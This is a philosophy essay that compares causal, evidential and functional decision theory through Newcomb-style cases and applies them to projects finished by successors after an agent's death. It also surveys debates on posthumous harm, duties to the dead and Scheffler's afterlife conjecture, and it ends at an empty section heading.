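# Decision theory and what others do after an agent's death

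## Three decision theories and two ways of facing death

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when she is unsure what her options will lead to. It uses her beliefs and desires to rank the acts open to her. Most of its textbook cases concern bets, exams and games, where the agent is still alive for the outcome. But people also make wills, begin work that others will have to finish, and keep promises to parents who have died. These choices rely on the familiar but rarely stated assumption that other people will go on living after the agent dies. The philosopher Scheffler (2024), in a Tanner lecture, takes this for granted about his own death and believes that most of us do the same.

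Suppose an old lexicographer has spent thirty years on a dictionary of a language with few speakers left. She has reached M and will not live to finish. She could spend her last good year putting her notes in order or being with her grandchildren. If she works on the notes, she will have wasted the year unless one of her successors, the people who will act after her death, takes up the dictionary.

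In another case, the person deciding is the survivor. A man's aunt has died and left him her house. She had asked him to keep the orchard behind it, and she chose him over his cousins because she expected he would. A builder has offered him a good price for the land, and no living person minds what he does with it. His aunt made her choice before he makes his, and she will never learn what he decides.

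### Credence, utility and the word "if"

An agent's credence function gives each proposition a number between 0 and 1 that measures how confident she is that it is true. Her utility function gives each outcome a number that measures how much she wants it. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by her credence that each outcome will come about if she performs the act. Barnett starts from these definitions, and from the principle that an agent should choose an act with the highest expected utility, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*.

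The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses "utility" for the extent to which an agent wants an outcome, whatever her motive, so utility in this sense is distinct from pleasure and welfare. One of its examples is a soldier who chooses a painful death to save her comrades. Their survival can have high utility for her even though she will not be there to enjoy it. The lexicographer may likewise assign a high utility to a finished dictionary forty years from now. Decision theory allows her to care about that but does not require her to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes the subject as a minimal account of rationality that sets aside which values are appropriate.

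Suppose a student reasons that she will either pass her exam or fail it, that in both cases an evening off is more fun than an evening of study, and that she should therefore not study. Her mistake is to ignore how studying affects her chance of passing. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives numbers for this case. Passing is worth 1 to her if she studies and 5 if she does not, and failing is worth −8 and −2 respectively. Studying raises her chance of passing from 20% to 90%, so it has an expected utility of 0.1, compared with −0.6 for not studying. The lexicographer would make the same mistake if she reasoned that others will either finish the dictionary or abandon it, so she may as well go to the seaside. Decision theorists agree that the chances must be allowed to vary with the act but disagree, as Barnett observes, about which kind of dependence between act and outcome should count.

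### Causes and news

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule to choose the act that can be expected to cause the best outcome. It has several formulations, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives a compact one that the philosopher David Lewis published in 1981:

CDT: EU(a) = Σₖ P(k) · u(k & a)

Here *a* is an act, P is the credence function and u is the utility function. Each *k* is a dependency hypothesis, a complete account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does now. The sum runs over all such hypotheses.

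Suppose the lexicographer wants her notes to go to a university library, and values that at 100 and the trouble of signing a will at −1. Her credence is 0.6 that the library will get the notes only if she signs, 0.3 that it will get them either way (her family might hand them over unprompted), and 0.1 that it will never get them. Signing is then worth 0.6 × 99 + 0.3 × 99 + 0.1 × (−1) = 89, and not signing is worth 0.3 × 100 = 30, so a follower of CDT signs. It doesn't matter that she will be dead before the library gets the notes, because an act can have effects after the agent dies, and CDT gives these no less weight than effects the agent lives to see.

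Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule to choose the act one would be gladdest to learn one had chosen. Its formula differs from Lewis's in a single place:

EDT: EU(a) = Σₖ P(k | a) · u(k & a)

P(k | a) is the agent's credence in *k* given that she performs *a*, or P(k & a) divided by P(a). The total is the act's news value, its expected utility given that the agent learns she performs it. Gustafsson and Mogensen (2025), in *Future generations and the evidential veil of ignorance*, note that learning you will make some choice can therefore be good news even if the choice only correlates with a good outcome and does nothing to cause it. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, makes the same distinction in statistical terms, with EDT concerning how strongly an act correlates with good outcomes and CDT concerning the act's effect on them.

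The decision theories agree about the will. If signing gives the lexicographer no evidence about which of her three hypotheses is true, then P(k | a) equals P(k), and the figures under EDT are also 89 and 30.

### Newcomb's problem

To contrast the theories, we need a case where an act is a sign of something good that it does not cause. The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard case in 1960. The first published discussion of it was Nozick's *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969).

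An agent stands in front of two boxes. The transparent one holds $1,000, and the opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor, meaning anyone who acts on a forecast of another agent's choice, put the million in the opaque box if he forecast that she would take only that box, and left it empty if he forecast that she would take both. His forecasts are right 99% of the time. He has already set up the boxes and left, and she knows all of this.

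| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let utility equal dollars. Under EDT, taking one box is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000, and taking both is worth 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000, so a follower of EDT takes one box. Under CDT, the agent starts from her present credence *p* that the million is there. Nothing she does now can alter the contents, so *p* is the same whichever option she chooses. Taking one box is worth 1,000,000*p* and taking both is worth 1,000,000*p* + 1,000, so a follower of CDT takes both, whatever *p* is.

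The conflict arises even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance. With these payoffs, taking one box has the higher news value whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

People who favour one box point out that one-boxers nearly always leave with a million and two-boxers nearly always with a thousand. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates the causal reply with airline passengers. Those in business class are richer on average than those in economy, but nobody gets rich by buying the more expensive ticket. Similarly, the one-boxers who won a million had it in front of them before they chose. In another example from the book, a friend who wants the agent to do well has seen inside the opaque box. She will advise taking both boxes whether it is full or empty, so the agent can follow her advice without hearing it. Lewis objected that in such cases EDT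 commends "an irrational policy of managing the news" about things outside one's control.

Neal (2026) notes in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that fifty-seven years of debate have not produced a consensus. Sjölander suggests one reason: authors keep asserting that one theory outperforms another without defining what it means for a theory to perform well. That is a fair criticism of the argument from the record, which shows that one-boxers end up richer but leaves open whether that means they chose well, since their choice did not put the money in the box.

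Neal thinks that someone could use ordinary statistical patterns in how people choose to build a predictor accurate enough to make the theories disagree, and that the rational act against such a predictor is to take both boxes. He makes an exception for near-perfect prediction, which would require the predictor to simulate the agent's thoughts. On a functionalist view of consciousness, the agent could not then tell whether she was the original or the simulation. Her choice might therefore determine what is in the box, so even CDT would favour taking one. The exception matters little for dealings with the dead, because aunts predict what their nephews will do from long acquaintance, not by simulating them.

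### Fixing the output of a procedure

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, proposed a third rule. Functional decision theory (FDT) is the rule to choose as if fixing the output of one's decision procedure wherever anyone runs or accurately models that procedure. In the notation used for the other two:

FDT: EU(a) = Σₖ P(k | do(D = a)) · u(k & a)

D is the output of the agent's decision procedure, and *k* need only specify the facts she cares about, such as whether the box is full. The "do" marks an intervention, a device from Judea Pearl's work on causation. To intervene is to set one variable by hand, recompute everything downstream of it, and leave the rest unchanged. CDT can also be written with interventions, but there the variable set by hand is the physical act. FDT's main change is to move the intervention from the act to the decision procedure behind it.

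In Newcomb's problem, a follower of FDT takes one box. She calculates the same expected payoffs as under EDT, 990,000 for taking one box and 11,000 for taking both. Her reason is that the predictor used an accurate model of her reasoning, so if she concludes that she should take one box, the model almost certainly gave the same answer.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the link between her choice and the forecast subjunctive dependence. Two events are subjunctively dependent when their outcomes depend on the same decision procedure, whether or not one event causes the other. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) describes this as several implementations of one mathematical function agreeing for logical rather than causal reasons. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of two pocket calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Anyone who sees one return 7336 for 6288 + 1048 can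 be nearly sure what the other will return for the same sum, though no signal passes between them. If both calculators are also pink, that is a coincidence, because one would still be pink if the other's owner had bought a green model.

The contrast between sums and colours separates FDT from EDT, as a medical example shows. Suppose that smoking does no harm, but that a gene causes both a taste for smoking and cancer. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* assigns utility 1 to smoking without cancer, 0 to abstaining without cancer, −9 to smoking with cancer and −10 to abstaining with cancer. The agent's credence in cancer is 0.8 if she smokes and 0.2 if she does not. The news value is then −7 for smoking and −2 for abstaining, so a follower of EDT gives up a harmless pleasure to avoid a bad sign. Some versions of EDT escape this result, as Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge. Like a follower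 of CDT, a follower of FDT smokes, in her case because a gene does not model anyone's reasoning.

FDT requires an agent to ask what would happen if her decision procedure gave a different output. Mathematics fixes that output, so she is asking about something impossible, much as if she asked what would follow if 6288 + 1048 were not 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of such reasoning and regard this as the theory's main drawback compared with CDT. They mention a variant that would condition on D = a, in the manner of EDT, but they knew of no definition of conditional probability that works for false statements of logic. Their formula therefore takes as given a description of what depends on the procedure. They consider how to infer that description from observation to be perhaps the largest open problem for the theory.

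The problem is pressing for anyone who thinks about successors, because successors are usually people who may or may not be like oneself, rather than predictors. The nearest standard case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects must each decide separately whether to confess. In the version in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, each serves five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves eight years. Confessing is better whatever the partner does, so a follower of CDT confesses. But if the agent is 80% confident that her partner will choose as she does, silence has an evidential expected utility of −2.4 and confessing has one of −4, so a follower of EDT stays silent.

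The 80% figure alone does not settle what FDT recommends. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, the agent cooperates with a psychological twin, who reaches the same conclusions as she does through the same considerations. If two suspects tend to act alike only because they grew up under the same code of silence, their choices may be no more closely linked than the colours of the two calculators.

### Mattering, making a difference, being evidence

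A posthumous outcome is a state of affairs that comes about after the agent's death. We can ask whether it matters to her, whether her choice makes a difference to it, and whether her choice is evidence about it. When she writes a will, the answer to all three questions is yes, which makes them easy to confuse.

An outcome can matter to someone who has no influence over it. Nolan (2005), in *Selfless Desires*, points out that many people prefer that the Axis lost the Second World War, even if that meant they would never have been born. They can't affect the result, but their preference shows in what they regret and celebrate, and in the bargains they might strike with a charlatan who claimed to own a time machine. Nolan is arguing against Lewis's theory that every desire is at bottom a desire about oneself, so that someone who wants a world without misery really wants to *live* in such a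 world. Nolan objects that this turns a wish that terrible things not happen into a wish not to be around when they do.

His examples are harder than the lexicographer's because they involve worlds in which the person never exists. She will have existed in the world where her successors finish the dictionary, so even Lewis's theory can accommodate what she wants. Her utility function represents only her desire for the finished book, and whether the book could be good *for her* once she is dead is a separate dispute about well-being.

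Whether the lexicographer's choice makes a difference depends on what it causes, and she has more influence than she may think. Well-ordered notes are easier for someone else to work from than a heap of slips. If ordering them raises the chance that someone will finish the dictionary, CDT counts that effect in full.

Her choice may also be evidence about people she cannot reach. Suppose she believes that scholars abroad, who will never hear of her, will face the same decision over a neighbouring language after she has died, and she wants their dictionary finished too. Putting her own notes in order is some evidence that people like her do such things, and therefore that those scholars will. Under CDT this evidence adds nothing to the value of the year's work, since her diligence has no effect on theirs. Under EDT it adds value. Under FDT it does so only if those scholars will decide by the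 same reasoning as she does. Yudkowsky and Soares state that the three formulas give the same answer wherever everything that correlates with the act does so because the act causes it. The theories therefore disagree only where the link between the choice and the outcome is not causal, and caring about what happens after one's death is not enough by itself to make them disagree.

The nephew's choice is a harder test because keeping the orchard can have no causal effect on whether his aunt trusted him. Under CDT, he may still have reason to keep it if he values keeping faith with her for its own sake. The formula allows this because it assigns utility to *k* and *a* together, so the outcome includes how he treats her wishes. If he doesn't value keeping faith with her and has no use for apples, he sells to the builder.

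Under EDT, the aunt's forecast of his conduct gives him no reason to keep the orchard, even though she acted on it as Newcomb's predictor did. He already knows that she left him the house, so keeping the orchard would be no further evidence that she did. Only FDT might still count her forecast as a reason to keep it, as it does the driver's in Parfit's hitchhiker, where a rescued man must decide whether to pay someone who saved him because she expected payment. Even then, it depends on whether the aunt foresaw his choice by following his reasoning or merely hoped he would keep the orchard.

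## How events after death can be good or bad for the person who died

The lexicographer can want her dictionary finished without thinking that this would benefit her, and the nephew can keep the orchard out of respect for an aunt who he believes can no longer benefit from anything. But people often say they do such things for the sake of the dead, and some mean it literally. If they are right, what the nephew does with the land makes a difference to how well his aunt's life went, and he has to weigh her interests against the builder's money.

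### What the theories of well-being allow

A theory of well-being specifies what is good or bad for a person in itself, rather than because of what it leads to. In *Posthumous Harm*, Heathwood (2025) examines the three main kinds of theory and finds that two of them allow for harm and benefit after death. He assumes that there is no afterlife and that people stop existing when they die.

The exception is hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain are good or bad for anyone in themselves. The dead feel neither, so nothing that happens later can help or hurt them. But in a variant of hedonism from the philosopher Fred Feldman, the worth of a pleasure depends partly on whether what one is pleased about is true. If the lexicographer takes pleasure in the thought that others will finish her work, and they never do, the pleasure was worth less to her than it seemed.

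According to the desire-satisfaction theory, it is good for a person when what she wants comes about and bad for her when it does not, whether or not she finds out. In Heathwood's example, Zed wants his survivors to cremate him, but they bury him instead. The unrestricted form of the theory implies that the burial is bad for Zed.

According to an objective-list theory, certain things are good or bad for people regardless of their attitudes toward those things. Many of these lists include knowledge as a good. If false belief is correspondingly bad, then an actor who dies convinced that a certain director will win an Oscar next year has one more bad thing in his life if the director loses. Aristotle thought that dishonour and the misfortunes of one's descendants could be bad for the dead, and he did not say that this was true only if the dead minded.

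Philosophers disagree about which theory of well-being is true, so much of the argument relies on cases. Thomas Nagel described a man whose friends betray him and mock him behind his back, but who never learns of it or suffers for it. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give someone the experience of writing a great novel while she floated in a tank. Many people judge that the betrayed man is badly off, and that a real life is better than one in the tank that feels the same. If they are right, events can be good or bad for someone without affecting her experience, which might suggest that events after her death can be good or bad for her too.

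That conclusion is too quick, because the betrayed man exists when he is betrayed and a dead person does not. Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us because we never exist at the same time as it, and his argument applies just as well to whatever follows death. It relies on what Heathwood, following Jeff McMahan, calls the Existence Requirement: an event is bad in itself for someone at a time only if she exists at that time. The requirement does not apply to events that are bad only because of what they cause. A company that dumps toxic waste beside a house can harm a child born there two years later, because the child exists by the time the poison affects her. An event after death cannot harm the dead person in this way, because she will not exist at any later time.

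### The living person as the one who suffers the harm

George Pitcher and Joel Feinberg, both writing in 1984, answered Epicurus by arguing that an event after death harms the person as they were when alive. On their view, when the nephew sells the orchard after his aunt's death, the sale is bad for the living woman who wanted him to keep it. Feinberg had earlier proposed that people's interests survive them and are themselves harmed. He gave this up because it treated each interest as "a little person in its own right".

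Scarre (2013), in *The vulnerability of the dead*, defends the Pitcher-Feinberg view with the case of Brown, who brings up his children to defend his religion. If they abandon it as soon as he is buried, his efforts were already futile while he was making them, whereas if they persist, he was succeeding. Scarre adds that Pitcher and Feinberg claim only that later events can be bad for the person who was once alive. They agree that nothing can harm a person who no longer exists, although critics often attack them as if they thought otherwise.

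The aunt might be worse off on the day the diggers arrive, but she no longer exists then. Heathwood has a further objection to this answer that doesn't depend on death. Suppose a woman who has just become a baseball fan wishes that the Los Angeles Dodgers had won the 2018 World Series, which they lost. If a frustrated desire harms someone at the time of the thing desired, she was worse off in 2018, even though she did not yet care about baseball.

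The other simple answer is that the aunt was worse off while she had the desire. She certainly existed then, and most defenders of posthumous harm, including Feinberg, accept this date. Steven Luper favours it too, but concedes that it is awkward because people do not usually think they have got what they want until it happens. A few philosophers instead deny that the harm has a date. Headaches are plainly bad for people at particular times, so only some harms could be exempt from having a date, and Heathwood thinks it would be ad hoc to exempt posthumous harms alone. Dating the harm to the desire looks like the least bad option, but it invites the objection that the nephew would then be affecting the past.

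### Fulfilment without backward causation

Suppose Mia lights a cigarette and says it is her last, but five years later she smokes another. In Heathwood's version of this standard reply, the later cigarette makes it true that the earlier one was not her last, but it does not change the earlier one. Mia's claim was about the future, so its truth depended on what happened later.

Desires about the future work in the same way. The aunt wanted the orchard to still be there after her death. Her desire is fulfilled if it is still there and frustrated if it is not. The nephew's signature causes the trees to be cut down, through ordinary causation that runs forwards in time. Because she wanted the orchard to remain, its loss means that her desire is frustrated. The loss has no effect on her earlier life, including her moods and her last illness.

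If he is going to sell, it was true all along that her wish would fail, although nobody could have known it, so he does not change the past by selling. This assumes that statements about the future are already true or false. Someone who rejects that assumption can hold that the wish becomes frustrated only when the trees fall. Heathwood thinks this alternative may have serious problems, but backward causation is not one of them.

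The philosopher James Stacey Taylor accepts that later events can settle the truth of earlier claims, but he replies that defenders still have to show that *harm* can also depend on later events without backward causation. Heathwood answers with the principle that anyone who has a frustrated desire at some time is worse off at that time because of it. The felling makes the aunt's desire a frustrated one, so the principle implies that she was worse off while she had it. This answers the objection about backward causation, but the dispute now depends entirely on the principle, which a person who doubts that unfelt frustration matters will reject.

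This point matters for causal decision theory (CDT). It is already fixed that the aunt had the wish, and selling causes the trees to come down. Together these facts entail that her wish failed, so a follower of CDT who cares about her wish can count its failure against selling. The nephew can therefore affect whether his aunt got what she wanted, though not whether she trusted him. Newcomb's million is different because it is already either in the box or not, and its being there does not consist even partly in any later choice.

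### Can a life be worse if nothing in it changes?

Taylor denies that thwarting people's interests after their deaths affects their lives at all. Christopher Belshaw holds that harm has to do with a person's "internal condition", which the dead do not have. He asks readers to imagine spending years on a book that flops after they die. Their experience would have been the same if it had sold well.

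Luper thinks that a project's success after a person's death can be good for him because of what he put into it. He gives the example of a researcher who devotes much of his life to finding a cure for lung cancer within ten years. Someone finds a cure in that time, but only after the researcher has died, and Luper counts the discovery as good for him. Belshaw grants that the man had an interest in a cure, but denies that a posthumous cure could be *in his interests* and complains that Luper gives no reasons. Scarre replies that Belshaw has assumed an experiential account of well-being, which is the point in dispute. That seems right, but it gives neither side an advantage.

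Scarre tries to break the tie with two examples. King Priam of Troy lived to see the Greeks destroy his city and kill his children. If he had died while their fleet was still at sea and nobody in Troy suspected anything, he would have escaped the anguish, but Scarre finds it hard to believe that all would have been well with him. The second example points the other way. A painter, Vin Gough, craves critical acclaim, gets only ridicule, and dies poor and miserable. Decades later, galleries pay millions for his pictures, but it sounds strained to say that this raised his well-being while he was alive.

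Scarre attributes the difference to what each description makes the reader think about, which is the solidity of what Priam built and how wretched the painter felt. The verdicts change if the details do. A Priam who wanted only to live in luxury up to his last breath loses nothing when Troy falls afterwards, and a painter who confidently worked for posterity gets what he wanted. The explanation is plausible, and the lexicographer is much closer to the confident painter than to the wretched one. A sceptic can still say that Priam's life makes a sadder story but was no worse for him.

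People who accept the desire-satisfaction theory rarely think that every desire counts. Derek Parfit imagined meeting a stranger with a disease believed to be fatal, and strongly wanting him to recover. The stranger does recover, but the two never meet again. It is hard to believe that the recovery makes Parfit's life go better. Parfit therefore suggested counting only desires about one's own life. Others would count only a person's aims, meaning the things she acts to bring about. Mark Overvold went further and counted only desires for events that require the person to exist at the time, which rules out posthumous harm.

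Under either of the milder restrictions, it can be good for the lexicographer if her own dictionary is completed. The dictionary she hopes scholars abroad will write is more like the stranger's recovery, since she wants it but has no part in it. Scarre would make this distinction less firmly. He argues that if saving Venice was most of a woman's reason for living, the city's fate after her death can make her life more or less successful, however remote it looks to others.

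### Well-being that outlasts the person

Pitcher and Feinberg hold that the harm occurs before death. In *Value after death*, Frugé (2022) argues for the stronger claim that the dead still have well-being, which can rise and fall. On his view, a person can have value at a given time as long as she was alive earlier.

One of Frugé's arguments concerns Aggie, an agricultural entrepreneur on holiday on a remote island. Back home, Aggie's life's work collapses in stages from Friday to Monday as funding, contracts and permits disappear. No news reaches the island, and on Sunday a shark kills Aggie. Frugé thinks the failures clearly harm Aggie from Friday to Sunday. It seems arbitrary to him to say that Monday's failures do no harm, or that they harm Aggie only on the earlier days. But Pitcher and Feinberg can treat Monday's failures like the others, by saying that every failure, before and after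 Aggie's death, was bad for Aggie during the time when Aggie wanted the business to flourish.

Frugé's other argument is about death itself. Dethora dies of cancer at eighty with a lifetime total of 90 units of well-being. If she had been cured, she would have lived another twenty years and reached 130. On the usual account, her death is bad for her because 90 is less than 130. Frugé objects that if the dead have no well-being, then from the time she would have died anyway, her total is zero in either case, and her death is no longer bad for her. He concludes that people must keep the value of their lives after they die. An obvious reply is that it will always be true that she had 90 and would have had 130. Frugé rejects this as a mere fact about the past, but it is not clear that a death needs anything more to be bad.

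Frugé must also explain how well-being can exist when nobody is there to have it. He once suggested that people persist after death as abstract objects, and now leans towards treating well-being as a kind of artifact. For example, a composer might write a rule that turns five centuries of city temperatures into notes, then die immediately, and the piece would keep growing. Frugé calls such cases suggestive rather than decisive, which is fair, since a score does not need anyone to be faring well or badly.

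### Desires that change before death

The desire-satisfaction theory has its own difficulty with time. Richard Brandt's six-year-old son decides that he would like to ride a roller-coaster on his fiftieth birthday. Nobody thinks his family should plan for this if he no longer wants to at fifty. Desires therefore seem not to count once a person no longer has them, and the dead no longer have any desires.

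People want many things only on condition that they still want them when the time comes. A boy may want to go on a ride when he is fifty on that condition, and if he no longer wants to by then, missing the ride doesn't thwart his desire. Wishes about one's remains are different, because nobody wants to be cremated only on condition that they still want it at the time. This difference supports the view that events after death can harm the person who died. But the boy might have insisted that he wanted the ride *even if* he changed his mind, and missing it at fifty still seems no harm to him.

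David Boonin's solution is to distinguish making someone's life as a whole worse from making the rest of it worse. Denying the man his ride may reduce the satisfaction in his life as a whole without worsening the part that remains. Asker (2024), in *Posthumous Harm and Changing Desires*, shows that this does not deal with every case. Alex wants Maya Angelou's poem *Still I Rise* read at his funeral. After careful thought he decides that he wants her *On Aging* instead, and then he dies. Neither desire was conditional on his continuing to have it. If his family reads *On Aging*, they satisfy one desire and frustrate the other. Alex has no remaining life, so both effects are on his life as a whole, and they cancel out if the desires were equally strong. This implies that it makes no difference to Alex which of the two poems his family reads, which can't be right.

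Asker prefers an amendment that Luper has endorsed, on which frustrating a desire harms a person if she does not abandon it (change her mind about it) before the time it concerns. Alex abandoned his wish for *Still I Rise*, but his wish for *On Aging* ended only because he died, which does not count as abandoning it. Douglas Portmore objects that if Alex had kept switching between the poems, the date of his death would determine which wish counted. He also finds it implausible that a late infatuation could make a wish someone held and worked for over many years irrelevant. Asker replies that the amended principle gives only a sufficient condition for harm. It leaves open whether frustrating an abandoned desire is also harmful, and a defender of posthumous harm need only show that some posthumous harm exists.

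This works as a defence of the claim that posthumous harm exists, but it is less useful to a survivor. If the aunt had kept changing her mind about the orchard for thirty years, her nephew would want to know how much weight to give her final view, and he can't work that out from a sufficient condition for harm.

Heathwood also considers whether the whole debate might be moot because people care much less about their past pains than their future ones. Parfit imagined a patient who either had ten hours of painful surgery yesterday or will have one hour tomorrow, with no memory of it in either case. Most people would hope to be the patient who had the ten hours. If harms stop mattering once they are past, the boy's family can ignore his old desire, but the nephew can ignore his aunt's too, since the harm to her lies in her lifetime. Heathwood notes that this bias is less obviously rational for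 unfelt harms than for pain, and that it may not extend to third parties. The nephew is a third party, so he would need an argument for relying on it.

### Wasted sacrifices and unanswered injustice

Some philosophers think that the living can wrong the dead without making them worse off. If they are right, much of this dispute can be left unsettled. Kaczmarek and Beard defend a view of this kind in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?* In their main case, Michael gives part of his liver to a stranger, Jeff, and shortens his own life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis within four months. They argue that Jeff has wronged Michael by squandering what Michael gave up. On their view, if someone goes beyond her duty and makes a great sacrifice, reasonably judging that it will let another person achieve a greater good, the beneficiary wrongs her by failing to promote that good.

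They apply this to the human species. Many people in the past made sacrifices for later generations. If humanity dies out, the good that those sacrifices made possible stops accumulating, so preventing extinction makes the sacrifices more worthwhile. Letting humanity die out would wrong the people who made them, even though it would be in no way worse for those people.

Finneron-Burns (2021), in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness*, finds the idea of realising the benefits of a sacrifice ambiguous. If a sacrifice is worthwhile only once its beneficiaries have realised its full benefits, someone has to specify when that happens. According to Kaczmarek and Beard, she also doubts that the living are betraying anyone's trust, because trust requires a prior agreement. If a man gives his neighbours a million dollars hoping they will start a college fund, and they spend it on a new kitchen,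 they have not betrayed his trust.

Kaczmarek and Beard answer that the neighbours do betray his trust, though perhaps with good enough reason, since giving up the kitchen would be a sacrifice of their own. The giver trusted them to respond to moral reasons, and such trust requires no agreement. On the ambiguity, they deny that there is any cut-off. Sacrifices are more or less worthwhile, and whether the beneficiary has an obligation depends on how much difference she can make, how much she would have to give up, and how well this fits with burdens she is disposed to bear anyway. This view avoids the demand for a dividing line, but the drawback is that beneficiaries always have some reason to get more out of a sacrifice, however much good it has already done.

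Finneron-Burns also objects that the argument assumes people benefit from being created. Kaczmarek and Beard admit the assumption but deny that it begs the question. They say the complaint belongs entirely to past benefactors, whose gifts did less good than they might have, and not to the happy people who were never created. They add that most people think it bad for a child to be created into misery, and that many are grateful to those who averted nuclear war, even though they would not otherwise have been born. Their answer is consistent, but the step from Michael's case to history is weaker. Jeff knew who had given him the liver and what it was for, whereas past generations gave things up for many reasons and seldom for the survival of the species.

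In *Duties to the Dead*, Stemplowska starts from injustice instead of sacrifice. She believes that people can benefit the dead, but her argument would hold even if nothing could alter a dead person's well-being. Suppose a thief takes a novelist's only manuscript from her publisher. Returning it removes an obstacle to her becoming a published novelist, whether or not she is still alive. Stemplowska argues that justice must give some weight to what people care about, because respecting them includes respecting their own view of what is valuable. People care about many things beyond their own welfare and lifetimes. Such concerns are not eccentric, given Scheffler's suggestion that they help give present lives their meaning.

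Ronald Dworkin held that a government should make people equal in their personal circumstances, not in how far the world matches their ideals. Stemplowska replies that a policy preventing everyone from realising any of their deepest wishes for the world would need a special justification, even if it harmed nobody. On her view, survivors can reduce an injustice after its victim has died. If someone murders an activist who was about to give money to a forest fund, another person's donation achieves part of what the murder prevented, provided that the activist cared about the forest and not only about being the one to give. Her view does not require survivors to advance racist projects or to accept every burden, however great.

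A helper ought to ask a living victim first, because she might change her mind. A dead person can't, so Stemplowska thinks that a goal she held at death remains hers, although survivors become less sure how to apply it as circumstances change. The argument gives the nephew less basis for acting than it gives the activist's friends, because his aunt suffered no injustice.

### Preferences about times when one does not exist

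All these positions assume that a living person can want something about a time after her death. A sceptic might deny this and hold that nothing can fulfil a preference once the person who had it has died. But people have preferences about places where they are not. A man can want there to be milk in the fridge before he opens the door, and want his brother in another city to be alive. If preferences about distant places can be fulfilled, the sceptic needs to explain why preferences about times after death can't be.

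He might say that people really care about signals that will eventually reach them, such as the sight of the milk. He would then have to be indifferent to an assault on someone he loves, as long as he never heard of it. He would also have to accept that what a person can want depends on exactly when that person stops existing. Suppose someone much like the lexicographer lives in the next century. The lexicographer could now want things for that century only if the two count as the same person, and that boundary is blurred on most accounts of personal identity.

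Fulfilment can be defined with or without the requirement that the person who has the preference be alive. Both definitions are coherent, and the choice between them depends on what the concept is for. Decision theory uses it to rank outcomes by how much the agent wants them, so the definition without the requirement is the natural one there. The lexicographer may therefore keep the high utility she gives to a finished dictionary, even if Taylor and Belshaw are right that it could not be good for her.

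If she comes to agree with Pitcher and Feinberg, she should not automatically raise that utility, because it already measures how much she wants the dictionary finished. She should add the benefit to herself only if she also wants her own life to go well and had not already counted that desire. The nephew, her nearest counterpart among the living, may assign positive utility to his aunt's wish coming true because he thinks it good for her, because he thinks he would wrong her otherwise, or just because she wanted it.

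## How expectations about successors change the value of present projects

The lexicographer needs some idea of how likely the dictionary is to be finished before she can decide how to spend her last good year, whatever her reasons for wanting it finished. Suppose the time and effort count 20 against doing the work, her enjoyment of it counts 15 in favor, and a finished dictionary would count a further 40. Nobody can finish it without her notes. Let *q* be her credence that successors will finish it if she does the work, and let not doing the work be worth 0.

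EU(work) = 15 − 20 + 40*q* = 40*q* − 5

The work is worth starting only if *q*, the probability that someone will take it up, is greater than 1/8. If *q* is 1/2, the work is worth 15. If she learns that nobody will ever take it up, it is worth −5, even though she would spend the year the same way and enjoy it just as much.

For any project with cost *c*, enjoyment *e* and further value *f*, the threshold for *q* is (*c* − *e*)/*f*. If the enjoyment exceeds the cost, the project is worth starting whatever successors do. Projects that need several successors in turn are less likely to be finished than they look. If three more lexicographers must each continue the work, each with an independent chance of 1/2 of doing so, *q* is exactly 1/8. This equals the first lexicographer's threshold, so she has no more reason to work than not to.

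This calculation holds under all three decision theories, as long as her choice gives no evidence about her successors' choices and does not come from the same decision procedure as theirs. Her year becomes more valuable only because her belief about the future changes, which requires no backward causation.

### Doomsday and infertility

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Scheffler imagines people learning that there will soon be no successors for any project. Altshuler (2020) describes Scheffler's two cases in *The Significance of Future Generations*. In the doomsday scenario, you will live to a normal age, but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. In the infertility scenario, which comes from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, everyone now alive can live out a normal life, but no more children will be born. The infertility scenario removes a distraction,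 because nobody you love dies early.

Scheffler uses "afterlife" to mean the survival of humanity after one's own death. His afterlife conjecture is that people who expected no such afterlife would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities, see less reason to pursue them, and become emotionally detached from them. His main example is cancer research, which may well not produce a cure within the researcher's lifetime. Altshuler adds campaigns against racial discrimination, whose largest benefits may come generations later, and traditions such as rabbinical study and Cajun cooking, which people usually want others to continue after they die.

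For the cancer researcher, the conjecture follows from the calculation, because *q* falls to zero and she loses the 40. But Scheffler thinks the 15 would shrink too. Writers and painters work with a future audience in mind, and he suspects that even games, music and sex would give less pleasure to people who knew they were among the last. This part of the conjecture is more contentious. If a pastime has no bearing on posterity, gives 15 in enjoyment and has drawbacks of 10, it would still be worth pursuing in the doomsday scenario unless it became a third less enjoyable.

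Harry Frankfurt replied that making a marvellous painting or string quartet could satisfy an artist even if nobody would be around to admire it. Susan Wolf suggested that personal relationships might come to matter more. In *Bootstrapping the Afterlife*, Altshuler answers Frankfurt by distinguishing between valuing a thing and valuing the labour of producing it. He imagines Frankfurt alone on an island with a quill and a scroll, certain that the sea will cover the island soon after his death. Frankfurt might still find Scheffler's thesis interesting, but Altshuler thinks most people in that position would not bother to write a reply, because creative work is hard and people do it partly for readers. That sounds right for many writers, though Frankfurt's argument requires only that some would carry on. How much less people would enjoy the work is a question about human psychology, and neither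 Frankfurt nor Altshuler can answer it by imagining himself in the scenario.

### Losing confidence and being right to lose it

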